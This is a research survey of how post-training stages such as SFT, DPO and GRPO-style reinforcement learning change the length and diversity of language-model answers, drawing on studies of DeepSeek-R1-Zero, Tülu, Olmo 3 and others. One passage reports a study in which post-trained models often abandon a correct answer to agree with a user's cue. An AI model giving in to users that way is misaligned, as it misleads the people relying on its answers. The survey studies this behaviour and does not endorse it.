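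Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. Two came from projects that had reproduced R1-Zero's growth in length, so their use of PPO doesn't rule out this explanation. But DeepSeek's report gives a version of GRPO without the division. If DeepSeek's code matched that formula, the bias can't explain R1-Zero's growth.

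### Removing the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues' corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant instead of the answer's length. It also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation, a step that had given extra weight to questions the model nearly always or almost never solved.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training a small Qwen2.5 base model with each on the same mathematics questions. Answers grew under both while the reward was rising. When the reward levelled off, answers kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter while keeping accuracy about the same. A test with a Llama model gave a similar result. Removing the division by length also removes the extra encouragement for short right answers, so any reduction in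 length should come mainly from wrong ones. But the comparison changes two parts of the formula at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

Measurements of R1-Zero itself fit the theory less well. The same team compared its answers with those of its base model on the 500 mathematics questions, leaving out answers that hit the length limit:

| | Base model (characters) | R1-Zero (characters) | Growth |
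|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0-fold |
| Wrong answers | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9-fold |

If the division had caused most of the growth, wrong answers should have grown more than right ones, but both grew about eightfold. The comparison is imperfect because R1-Zero solved harder questions than its base model could, and harder questions may need longer solutions. Liu, Chen and colleagues think question difficulty also explains why wrong answers are longer than right ones. Still, the similar growth suggests that something other than the division lengthened R1-Zero's right answers.

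One result in *R²PO* (2026) looks more like the predicted pattern. After 100 steps of GRPO, right answers to grade-school mathematics questions still averaged 212 tokens, while wrong ones had grown from 281 to 295. But the test used only 100 questions, and the 5% increase is far smaller than R1-Zero's.

### Learning from wrong answers

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) also attribute longer answers to the way GRPO spreads an answer's advantage over its tokens. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With GRPO, right answers got slightly longer, while wrong ones first got shorter and then much longer. When they trained the model only on its right answers, length stayed about the same.

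They conclude that the growth is mostly an artefact. Their accuracy figures make this less certain, because the model trained only on right answers solved 54% of the Countdown problems, compared with 71% for GRPO. Learning from wrong answers evidently helped, but the experiment doesn't show whether the extra length was part of the reason.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, trained one copy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B only on right answers and another only on wrong ones. The starting model had already learned to imitate R1's long reasoning. Limiting answers to 8,192 tokens lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by 5.3 points for the model trained on wrong answers and by 3.8 for the one trained on right answers, which suggests that the first relied more on long answers. When the team repeated the training with the correction from Dr. GRPO, the drops were still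 4.9 and 3.7 points, and accuracy without the limit fell by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

So learning from wrong answers may lengthen responses even without the division. One possible reason is that a finished wrong answer includes an end-of-sequence token, and penalising the answer makes that token less likely too. In ordinary training, rewarding right answers has the opposite effect. But Mu and colleagues reported only accuracy for these runs, so their evidence about length is indirect.

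Penalties on wrong answers can also limit length. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) tried a published method that samples 16 answers and trains only on the eight shortest. Answers lengthened more than they did without the method. The researchers suspect this happened because the discarded answers included long wrong ones, which then went unpenalised.

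### Cases where answers got shorter

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that dividing by length has little effect in GRPO, because the pushes from right and wrong answers roughly balance. They think it matters more in group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a newer algorithm that treats each answer as a unit. GSPO replaces the token ratio ρ with

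s = ( p_new(answer) / p_old(answer) )^(1/n),

where n is the answer's length, so the division by length remains. GRPO's clipping ignores single tokens that have moved too far, but GSPO's ignores whole answers. With the settings that developers commonly use, it ignores more wrong answers than right ones. Right answers then dominate, and for these the division favours brevity.

Their experiments fit this account. Under otherwise identical settings, GRPO lengthened the answers of a Qwen model that handles images and text, while GSPO shortened them. The team then multiplied each answer's term in GSPO by its length to cancel the division, and called the result LUSPO. They compared the two on text:

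| Starting model | Tokens, GSPO | Tokens, LUSPO | AIME 2024, GSPO | AIME 2024, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7% | 83.6% |

Here, removing a division by length made answers longer and more accurate, whereas Dr. GRPO made them shorter at about the same accuracy. The same formula can explain both results, since its effect depends on whether right or wrong answers have more influence. Liu, Yin and colleagues argue that the division has little effect in GRPO, but they did not test this by running GRPO with and without it.

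Nohara and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two views. The division matters most when answers to the same question vary widely in length. In one Qwen3 base model, the standard deviation of those lengths was 1.1 times the average. With GRPO's usual division, that model's training was unstable, and its wrong answers became much longer than its right ones. The ratio was only 0.45 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which trained without trouble. Mu and colleagues found that removing the division made little difference for this same model.

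A seemingly minor engineering choice can make answers get shorter during training instead of longer. In early runs, Nohara and colleagues had a model write answers to 512 questions at a time, then updated it in batches of 32 questions, so by the later updates the model differed from the version that wrote the answers. Length and accuracy both fell during training. When they updated the model just once on each set of answers, length rose and accuracy held steady.

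### The difficulty of the questions

The choice of training questions can affect answer length as much as the algorithm does. Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, sorted geometry questions by how often a Qwen model solved them. Training only on questions it solved at most a quarter of the time made its answers much longer but barely improved accuracy. Training on questions it solved at least three quarters of the time made its answers shorter and more accurate. Similarly, when Liu, Yin and colleagues trained with GSPO, answers got shorter on one dataset but longer when they added harder mathematics questions.

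The simplest explanation is that hard questions need more working, so longer answers to them are more often correct. Xiao and colleagues point instead to GRPO's division of each answer's loss by its length, since models get more hard questions wrong and the division reduces the penalty per token for long wrong answers. However, GRPO also subtracts the group's average reward, so six wrong answers in a group of eight have the same total weight as the two right ones, and having more wrong answers doesn't necessarily give them more influence. Repeating the experiment with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by length, would help to separate the two explanations.

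On some tasks, longer reasoning brings little or no extra reward, and answers don't grow:

- **Ranking documents.** *Rank-R1* (2025) found no noticeable growth as rewards rose. Its authors suggest that the task is fairly easy and that the starting model had already learned to reason during earlier post-training.
- **Questions about images.** In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), reinforcement learning on a post-trained model quickly shortened its responses while accuracy rose. Rewarding length made them longer again but no more accurate.
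- **Questions about audio.** In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO shortened responses until they were close to zero tokens.

Answer length can also differ greatly between runs of the same algorithm. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports GRPO runs that used the same model and differed only in their random data seed. By the end of training, their average answer length ranged from 652 to 2,264 tokens.

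These results don't suggest that networks have a strong built-in preference for short or long text. A strong preference for short text would make R1-Zero's growth hard to explain, and one for long text would do the same for the audio result. Answers tend to grow where longer reasoning earns more reward, though the formula and the training settings can exaggerate or reverse the growth.

### How much reasoning helps

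To find out when further reasoning stops helping, Nohara and colleagues trained three small models many times, with penalties on length of different kinds and strengths. One of the penalties changes the reward to

(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − β · length · max(accuracy on the question, 1/G).

The length penalty per token is larger for questions that the model usually gets right. Models trained for the same number of steps with increasing values of β wrote answers of different average lengths.

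On most tests of mathematics and programming, accuracy rose with length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. The clearest example was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best model with a penalty got 24.7% right with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the model without one got 19.5% with over 12,000. But for Qwen3-1.7B, the model without a penalty did as well as the best penalised one, or slightly better.

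The longer answers still contained useful reasoning. The team sampled 16 or 64 answers to each mathematics problem and checked the most common result. As average length grew, the most common result was correct on more problems, even where the accuracy of single answers had stopped rising. More of the answers also differed from the most common one. If a model gives the right result in 45% of its answers to a problem and scatters the rest over many wrong results, the most common result is right, but a single answer is wrong 55% of the time.

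The best length also depends on how difficult the problems are. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics tests, accuracy kept rising as answers got longer, from 27.4% to 35.6% for the 1.7B Qwen3 model and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the 4B model across the lengths tested.

The team ruled out two simpler explanations with further tests on one of the models. The pattern held when they doubled the maximum length during testing, so the longest answers weren't failing just because they hit the limit. It also held when they compared models after equal computing time instead of equal numbers of steps. But a length penalty may change how a model reasons as well as how much it writes, so the curves don't show what would happen if only length changed.

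### Reasoning and the answer that users read

Most of the lengths in this section include both the reasoning and the final answer. DeepSeek's curve for R1-Zero covers the whole response, and Samineni and colleagues say they treat a response as one sequence. Many assistants hide the reasoning or show it in a separate panel, so thousands of extra tokens may increase the user's wait and bill without lengthening the reply they read. When a model writes its reasoning directly into the reply, the user sees all of the added length.

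Under RLVR, more reasoning can make a correct result more likely, but explaining that result at length in the final answer doesn't increase the reward. In mathematics, the program may check only a single number. The model therefore has little incentive to write longer final answers, but a habit learned in the reasoning could still affect them, because the same weights produce both.

DeepSeek-R1, the assistant that DeepSeek built after R1-Zero, had separate training for the text users read. DeepSeek added SFT and, in the last 400 steps of reinforcement learning, rewards from models trained on judgments of helpfulness and safety. For most requests, the helpfulness model scored only the final part of the response, not the reasoning. To reduce length bias, DeepSeek kept the preferred and rejected answers in that model's training data similar in length overall.

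*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the report, gives scores after each training stage. The reasoning-focused reinforcement learning stage raised the AIME 2024 score from 59.0% to 74.0%. On two tests of chat quality, it raised the first score from 50.1 to 55.8 and lowered the second from 77.0 to 73.2. The final stage, which included the helpfulness rewards, raised the first from 62.1 to 87.6 and the second from 75.6 to 92.3. These results fit the idea that RLVR mainly changes the reasoning and preference training mainly changes the reply, but the scores measure quality, not length.

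More reasoning doesn't consistently lead to a longer reply. The best evidence comes from YapBench, where turning on the reasoning mode made some assistants' final answers shorter and others' longer. These were finished assistants, though, and their developers may have trained the two modes differently.

Replies may also influence the length of reasoning, since Nemotron 3 Nano's reasoning grew during RLHF. To test whether longer reasoning also leads to longer replies, researchers could give everyday questions to checkpoints from a single RLVR run and measure the reasoning and replies separately. None of the RLVR studies discussed here did this.

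## Olmo and Tülu: measuring every stage of one model

To find out which stage of training changes a model's answers, researchers can save the model after every stage and give each copy the same questions. Most companies release only the finished assistant, sometimes along with its base model. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, also publishes the checkpoints in between, so outside researchers can compare each checkpoint with the one before it, although each stage also uses its own training data. The institute makes its Tülu models by post-training other developers' base models, mainly Meta's Llama, and trains its Olmo models from scratch.

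### Tülu 2 before and after DPO

In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2 at three sizes on about 326,000 examples, then applied DPO with the UltraFeedback preference data. They tested the models on AlpacaEval before and after DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Size | Average length after SFT | Average length after DPO | Change | Win rate after SFT | Win rate after DPO |
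|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1,248 | 1,437 | +15% | 73.9% | 85.1% |
| 13B | 1,034 | 1,414 | +37% | 78.9% | 89.5% |
| 70B | 1,011 | 1,414 | +40% | 86.6% | 95.1% |

These lengths are almost certainly in characters. In the DPO experiments described earlier, Lu and colleagues measured the same 13B models at 262 and 382 tokens, so the lengths here would work out to slightly under four characters per token.

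DPO lengthened answers at every model size, and the relative increase was more than twice as large for the two bigger models as for the smallest. But the smallest model had started with the longest answers, and all three finished within 23 characters of each other, so the preference data may have largely determined the final length.

Zephyr-Beta, another model in the same comparison, suggests that the preference data can't be the whole explanation. It was also trained with DPO, but it started from a different 7B base model, Mistral, and went through SFT on a different set of dialogues. Ivison and colleagues took Tülu 2's preference data and training settings from Zephyr-Beta, yet Zephyr-Beta's answers averaged 2,721 characters, nearly twice the length of Tülu 2's at the same size. Since the DPO stages were so similar, the difference probably came from the base model or the SFT examples.

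Some of the improvement in win rate may come from the judge's bias toward longer text, because AlpacaEval didn't correct for length at the time. The 7B model's win rate rose by 11 points, but its score on MT-Bench, which also uses GPT-4 as the judge, went from 6.30 to 6.27 out of 10. The two larger models improved on both tests.

The experiment doesn't show how SFT affected answer length, because the team did not run AlpacaEval on the base models. The SFT examples averaged 1,097 tokens, about four times as long as the 13B model's answers, but many were conversations with several turns, so this comparison doesn't show the effect of SFT either.

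### The length filter in Olmo 3

The Olmo 3 models, released in 2025, come in three lines that share a base model. Olmo 3 Think reasons before it answers, Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, and the RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Think and Instruct both went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

The developers built preference pairs for Instruct's DPO stage in two main ways. In some pairs, a large model (Qwen3-32B) wrote the preferred answer and a tiny one (Qwen3-0.6B) wrote the rejected answer, and no judge compared them. For others, a GPT model judged several answers to a prompt, and the developers used the worst as the rejected answer. They wanted a wide gap in quality because an earlier attempt, with nearly all answers from strong models, had not improved on their old data.

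The answers in a pair often differed in length as well as quality. Larger models tend to write more, and the GPT judge tended to prefer longer answers. In a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens (roughly 400 words) longer than the rejected one. In a fifth of the pairs from the large and tiny models, it was at least 564 tokens longer. The developers observed that models often learn this length bias along with the intended differences in quality, and then write much longer answers.

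They responded by filtering the ordinary chat and multi-turn pairs so that the two answers in each pair differed in length by at most 100 tokens, and left the other pairs, such as those for mathematics and code, unfiltered. The filter made the model's answers substantially shorter after DPO but lowered scores on tests where longer answers help, particularly the mathematics benchmarks AIME and MATH. But people almost always preferred the shorter model in informal internal tests, and the developers chose usability over the higher scores.

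Starting reinforcement learning from the length-controlled model also led to higher final scores than starting from the uncontrolled one, even though the uncontrolled model had scored higher after DPO. Training was also steadier on most benchmarks. The developers suggest that the limit of about 8,000 tokens per response at the 7B size gave the length-controlled model an advantage, since it could fit more useful work within that limit. If so, the advantage might shrink with a higher limit.

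This is good evidence that the preference data strongly affect how DPO changes answer length, because the filter changed the data but not DPO itself. However, removing pairs that differed greatly in length may also have removed some of the pairs that differed most in quality, so the model may have learned less about quality too.

The filter also limits what the published checkpoints can show about DPO in general, because the length of Olmo 3 Instruct's answers is partly a design decision. The developers tried several cut-offs and considered answer length when choosing the final DPO and reinforcement-learning checkpoints. When reinforcement-learning checkpoints had tied scores, they gave more weight to tests on which longer answers don't help.

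Benchmark scores by stage don't show whether answers, including chat answers, became longer. The 7B Instruct model solved 6.7% of the AIME 2024 problems after SFT, 23.5% after DPO and 44.3% after reinforcement learning. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 21.8% to 43.3% after DPO, then fell to 40.9% after reinforcement learning. The 32B model followed the same pattern, with a larger final drop, from 69.7% to 59.8%. The last stage evidently helped mathematics more than chat.

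### Long reasoning before the last stage

SFT for the Instruct line started from the Think model rather than the base model. The Think model had already been through its own SFT, on about 2.3 million examples of long reasoning. Starting there raised the average of ten benchmark scores from 44.5 to 47.8 and hardly affected the length of the answers. The second round of SFT used examples with the reasoning removed, which taught the model to answer succinctly, with no trace of the reasoning style.

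Olmo 3 Think could already write reasoning up to the limit of 32,000 tokens before reinforcement learning began. Its responses then lengthened only slowly, which the developers think is because SFT and DPO had already taught it to reason at length. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no SFT, went from hundreds of tokens to thousands during reinforcement learning. Long reasoning therefore seems to come from reinforcement learning in R1-Zero but mostly from earlier stages in Olmo 3 Think, so studying only one of these models could mislead us about the role of reinforcement learning.

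### How similar the answers become

Other studies of these checkpoints measure how concentrated a model's outputs are, either by how similar its answers to one prompt are or by how few words have a substantial probability at each step. These measures don't capture length, since an assistant that always answered "Jupiter" would be as concentrated as one that always recited the same 300 words about Jupiter.

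In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 versions of the 7B Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics and stories. Each version wrote 16 answers to every prompt. The researchers removed any reasoning, converted the final answers into vectors that represent their meaning, and averaged the distances between them. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

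| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its diversity at SFT and only a little more at DPO, whereas Instruct lost much more at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues link this difference to the data, since Think's reasoning examples came from only two models, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. Both lines ended up with about the same diversity.

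The −38 for Instruct compares its diversity after SFT with the base model's, but Instruct's own SFT stage raised diversity. Instruct started from Think after its SFT, when diversity had already fallen to 38% of the base model's, and Instruct's SFT brought it back up to 62%, a gain of 24 points. The researchers acknowledge that this recovery may come partly from retraining a model whose outputs had already narrowed, as well as from the broader data.

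Some of the loss in diversity was an improvement, because a model also becomes less diverse when it stops making varied mistakes. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on a set of small Python problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. Suppressing Think's reasoning made the model less accurate on mathematics and code but did not restore the lost diversity, so the narrowing is in the weights rather than a result of reasoning before answering.

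Diversity and length may still be linked. Lake and colleagues found earlier that a chat model's answers resembled each other partly because each one covered several points of view, which also takes more words. But this probably doesn't explain most of the diversity Instruct lost during DPO. The loss was largest on summaries and on questions about what a piece of code does, which leave little room for longer answers. The developers had also filtered the chat data for DPO to keep answers short.

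Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, works with the branching factor, which is the effective number of choices a model has for its next token. If four tokens each have a probability of 25%, the branching factor is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 1.2, because the model will almost always pick the same one. (The general formula is the exponential of the entropy.)

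The branching factor falls as an answer goes on, in base models as well as post-trained ones. When Yang replaced the start of an answer with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. So part of this fall comes from the text the model has already written. A long answer will tend to have a lower average branching factor than a short one for this reason alone, so a fair comparison between training stages has to match answer lengths.

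In OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the stage that reduced the branching factor most was reportedly SFT in the 7B model and DPO in the 13B model. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result would make it risky to apply findings from a 7B model to a larger one.

### Openings, headings and sign-offs

The studies of diversity cover little about the form of an answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tracked 25 features of form and content through the stages of two models, Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. The features included length in characters, headings, lists, stock openings such as "Certainly!" and closing offers of further help. Each model answered 263 open-ended prompts at least 30 times at every stage, and the researchers measured how much the two models' answers differed on each feature.

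Many of the differences in form became pronounced during SFT, when each model learned from its own set of examples. The two models' answers then became closer in meaning, with the average distance between them falling from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR. Over the same stages, the models came to differ more in whether they used headings, stock openings and closing offers, but less in how densely they used lists.

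These results measure the difference in length between models' answers, not the average length. If two models' answers both grew from 1,000 characters to 1,500, the difference would stay at zero. The measure can therefore show that two models' answer lengths came to differ at some stage, but not that a stage made both models' answers longer.

The base models were again hard to compare with the rest. Qiu and colleagues gave them three example answers, formatted in one version and plain in the other, and discarded responses that were incomplete or off topic or that contained stray text. They discarded 24% of the Olmo base model's responses after the plain examples and 9% after the formatted ones. For the finished Olmo and Tülu models, the share was below 2%. They therefore treat the base models as a point of reference and draw their conclusions from the three later stages.

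The same study compared 18 finished models. Two answers from the same model differed in length by 486 characters on average, and two answers from different models by 1,511. In five model families with a release every year from 2024 to 2026, the average difference in length between models grew by 31.5%. These differences would probably have shrunk if the usual sequence of training stages pushed every model towards the same length. The comparison is only suggestive, since the models also changed in size and architecture.

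### SFT that shortened answers

SFT can also make a model's responses much shorter. In *TÜDÜM*, Bingöl and Türkoğlu (2026) wanted Qwen3.5-27B to reason in Turkish when answering Turkish questions, because it tended to switch to English on hard ones. They fine-tuned it on 15,991 examples of Turkish reasoning, mostly in mathematics and science. The lengths below are average words per response, including the reasoning.

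| Test | Words before SFT | Words after SFT | Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 7,163 | 4,202 | −41% | 82.2% | 78.9% |
| Turkish MMLU (general knowledge) | 1,266 | 404 | −68% | 82.3% | 79.5% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 1,752 | 330 | −81% | 88.6% | 72.9% |

The starting model had already been post-trained and wrote long reasoning by default. The result therefore shows that SFT can drastically shorten a model's responses when the examples are shorter than what the model already writes, but it doesn't measure what SFT does to a base model.

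Bingöl and Türkoğlu think the length of their examples was part of the reason. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had written the mathematics examples, and the team had capped the length of both the reasoning and the final answers. Switching to Turkish could also have lowered the counts, because Turkish often uses a suffix where English needs a separate word, so the same reasoning takes fewer words. But the change of language alone could hardly explain a drop of 81%.

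Some of the lost text was probably useful, since scores fell on all three tests, and by almost 16 points on IFEval. But the share of AIME 2024 attempts in which the model reached the length limit while still reasoning also fell, from 15.6% before SFT to 2.2% after. The team then applied reinforcement learning with a small penalty on very long responses. The best checkpoint scored 86.7% on AIME 2024, higher than the original model, but its IFEval score recovered only to 74.9%.

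### An explanation that Mistral has not tested

*Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) compares how many tokens Mistral's models and Alibaba's Qwen 3 use on GPQA Diamond. Qwen 3 went through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems before a more general round of reinforcement learning. Ministral 3 Instruct had only SFT and an online form of DPO, in which the model writes two new answers to each prompt and a reward model ranks them. The paper says that the missing reasoning stage likely accounts for the difference in length.

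This explanation is plausible because reinforcement learning made reasoning much longer in other models. But the two families also differ in their pretraining, SFT examples and preference training. Testing the explanation would require training one of the models both with and without the reasoning stage, and Mistral reports no such test.

Another Mistral experiment shows that SFT can also produce this kind of length. The researchers added different amounts of long reasoning to the SFT examples for Ministral 3 Instruct. Adding more improved scores in science and mathematics, but it also led to excessive reflection, internal monologue and backtracking in the model's answers. In a published example, the model solves a problem about number bases, then writes "Wait" and checks the result another way. The researchers considered this style unnatural for a general chat model.

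The SFT method also mattered. Ordinary SFT made the reasoning version of Mistral's smallest model, with 3 billion weights, too verbose, and it often repeated itself or never stopped. Mistral then trained it to match the token probabilities of a larger reasoning model, Magistral Small 1.2, which reduced the verbosity. *Ministral 3* describes the problem only for the 3B model, which was also more sensitive to training settings than the 8B and 14B versions.

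### Whether one stage is responsible

For everyday replies, DPO is the stage with the strongest direct evidence of making answers longer. It lengthened Tülu 2's answers at all three sizes, and unfiltered preference pairs made Olmo's answers much longer. But neither result shows that DPO lengthens answers regardless of the data. In Olmo 3, adding one filter to the preference pairs made answers substantially shorter without changing the order of the stages.

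SFT moves a model towards the length of its training examples, so it can lengthen or shorten responses depending on how much the model was already writing. It shortened Qwen3.5's responses and removed the long reasoning from Olmo 3 Instruct, but it taught Olmo 3 Think to reason at length. SFT can also teach the headings and closing offers that later stages strengthen, even when it doesn't change the average length.

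Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers added thousands of tokens to R1-Zero's reasoning, but Olmo 3 Think was already reasoning at length when it reached that stage. Here too, the size of the effect depends on what the model has already learned. Measuring the model after each stage therefore gives that stage's effect only at that point in training, and the same stage might have had a different effect earlier or later.

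DPO lengthened Tülu 2's answers by 15% at 7B and 40% at 70B, although the 7B model's answers were longer before DPO. Most of the stage-by-stage studies use models of 7 or 8 billion weights, so their results may not apply to the much larger models behind commercial assistants.

Researchers can therefore identify the stage that lengthened a particular model's answers, such as DPO in Tülu 2, but not one stage that makes language models verbose in general. Averaging across many models would not solve this, because developers choose different data for the same stage. A better test would keep the method and starting model fixed and change only the data.

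## Swapping the training data between models

Researchers can test whether a trait comes from a pretrained model or from its fine-tuning data by training every model on every dataset. For example, two pretrained models and two datasets make four fine-tuned models. Models that share a dataset should resemble each other if the trait comes from the fine-tuning data, while those that share a pretrained model should if it comes from pretraining. Public checkpoints such as Olmo's don't allow this comparison, because each lineage contains only one combination of pretrained model and dataset.

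### Cross-tuning

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, called this design cross-tuning and used it to trace the origin of cognitive biases in language models. One is anchoring, where an irrelevant number shifts a later estimate. To measure it, they asked a model what share of a resource it would allocate to some purpose, with and without first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. They rescaled the difference between the answers to a score from −1 to 1, where near zero means no consistent bias. They scored 32 biases in this general way.

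The pretrained models were OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Both already had fine-tuned versions, OLMo's trained on Tülu 2's instruction data and T5's on Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks. The team chose them because fine-tuning had shifted some of their biases in opposite directions. On one test of belief bias, where prior beliefs interfere with judging an argument's logic, OLMo's score had fallen from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5's had risen from −0.03 to 0.50.

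Itzhak and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on each dataset separately, three times with different random seeds, which made 12 models. The seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights. To save computing time, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, about the size of the Tülu data.

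Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Even after averaging over three seeds, the new models' scores correlated only moderately with those of the original fine-tuned versions, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

To compare whole patterns of bias, the team treated each model's scores as a point and tested which way of sorting the models gave the clearest groups. The silhouette score in the table is near 1 when groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. K-means is an algorithm that groups the points without using any other information about the models. The distances are averages based on the 32 scores.

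| Models grouped by | Silhouette, 32 biases | Silhouette, 6,000 scenarios | Distance within groups | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| K-means | 0.104 | 0.052 | 1.203 | 1.334 |
| Random labels | 0.014 | 0.006 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining and that instruction data only adjust them. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had fully fine-tuned on Tülu 2 data or ShareGPT conversations. Models with the same pretrained base were about 11% closer to each other than models with different bases, while models with the same instruction data were 4% closer than models with different instruction data. Pretraining clearly had the larger effect, but the groups of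 models with the same base still overlapped a lot, with a silhouette score of 0.104.

OLMo-7B and T5-11B differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining text, so the experiment can't show which of these differences influenced the biases.

The experiment measured cognitive biases, not verbosity, and there are good reasons to expect a different result for length. Many Flan tasks have answers of a few words, while Tülu 2's data consist largely of conversations with full replies. SFT directly teaches a model when to stop, so the lengths of the 12 models' answers would probably group by instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues released their models, so anyone could easily check this by giving them all the same everyday questions and counting the tokens in their answers.

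A larger grid of models and datasets has the same limitation. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, fine-tuned ten pretrained models on each of ten datasets. The results grouped almost perfectly by model family and only weakly by dataset. But this grouping was based on the probabilities that the models gave to a fixed set of test items, often after training on just 1,000 examples. Two models can give similar probabilities to nearly every token of an existing text and still write answers of very different lengths.

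### A trait that post-training creates

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found evidence pointing the other way in a study of related biases, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy*. They looked at cases where a model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly but switches to a wrong answer because of a cue in the prompt. The cue might be a user's remark that another answer seems right (sycophancy), an irrelevant fact, or a fake earlier reply from the model. They tested the base and post-trained versions of five models on seven kinds of cue.

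Four of the five base models gave in 0.2% to 3.9% as often as their post-trained versions. Llama-3.1-8B's base version gave in 11 times, and its post-trained version about 5,950 times. Base models get fewer questions right to begin with, which could explain some of the gap in these raw counts. A separate test on OLMo 2 adjusts for this by looking only at questions the model could answer. The model gave in on 5.3% of them before SFT and 57.7% after.

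A base model might still have the tendency internally without acting on it. To check, Gupta and colleagues took prompts on which a post-trained model had either given in to the cue or resisted it, and ran them through the base model. They then measured how well the two groups could be separated using the base model's internal activity, with the same questions without the cue as a control. They scored separation by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In the four base models, adding the cue raised AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.09. In post-trained models, the internal direction associated with giving in scored 0.20 to 0.31 higher than a random direction.

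The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, whose base version gave in more often than its post-trained version, about 5,580 times compared with 3,680. This may be because Qwen's developers used earlier post-trained models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it, though nobody has tested that explanation. If so, some newer base models may have picked up habits from assistants, possibly including long answers.

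The results of the two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Suppose one model's answers grow from 50 tokens to 250 during post-training and another's from 150 to 350. Post-training caused all of the growth in both, but the 100-token difference between the finished models existed before it. Gupta and colleagues measured something like the growth, and Itzhak and colleagues something like the difference. For length, the reason assistants write so much could likewise differ from the reason one assistant writes more than another.

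### Changing one ingredient at a time

DatologyAI's concise model and Qwen3.5-4B, compared earlier, come from different companies and differ in many ways, but some experiments measure length while changing a single factor. In one, also from *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, DatologyAI trained the same vision-language model on a public dataset, MAmmoTH-VL, and on its own curated version of that dataset.

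At 4 billion weights, the model trained on curated data was 14.2 percentage points more accurate and needed 0.41 trillion calculations per correct answer, compared with 0.96 trillion. DatologyAI estimates calculations per correct answer from model size, answer length and accuracy, so the figures imply that curation cut answers to a little over half their previous length. This is strong evidence that training data alone can shorten answers without making them worse. The reduction is far smaller than the 40-fold difference from Qwen3.5-4B, most of which must come from other differences between the models, such as Qwen's use of reasoning in its responses. Although DatologyAI calls its method pretraining curation, the experiment is closer to a test of SFT data because MAmmoTH-VL consists of questions with answers. Curation also changed more than the length of the examples.

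*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO with the same settings to ten base models, and responses got longer in nine. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from about 300 tokens to over 1,200, while the length of two Qwen2.5 models' responses changed slowly. Mistral-7B's long responses were mostly gibberish in several languages. The researchers adapted the prompts and question difficulty to the weaker models, so the base model wasn't the only thing that varied.

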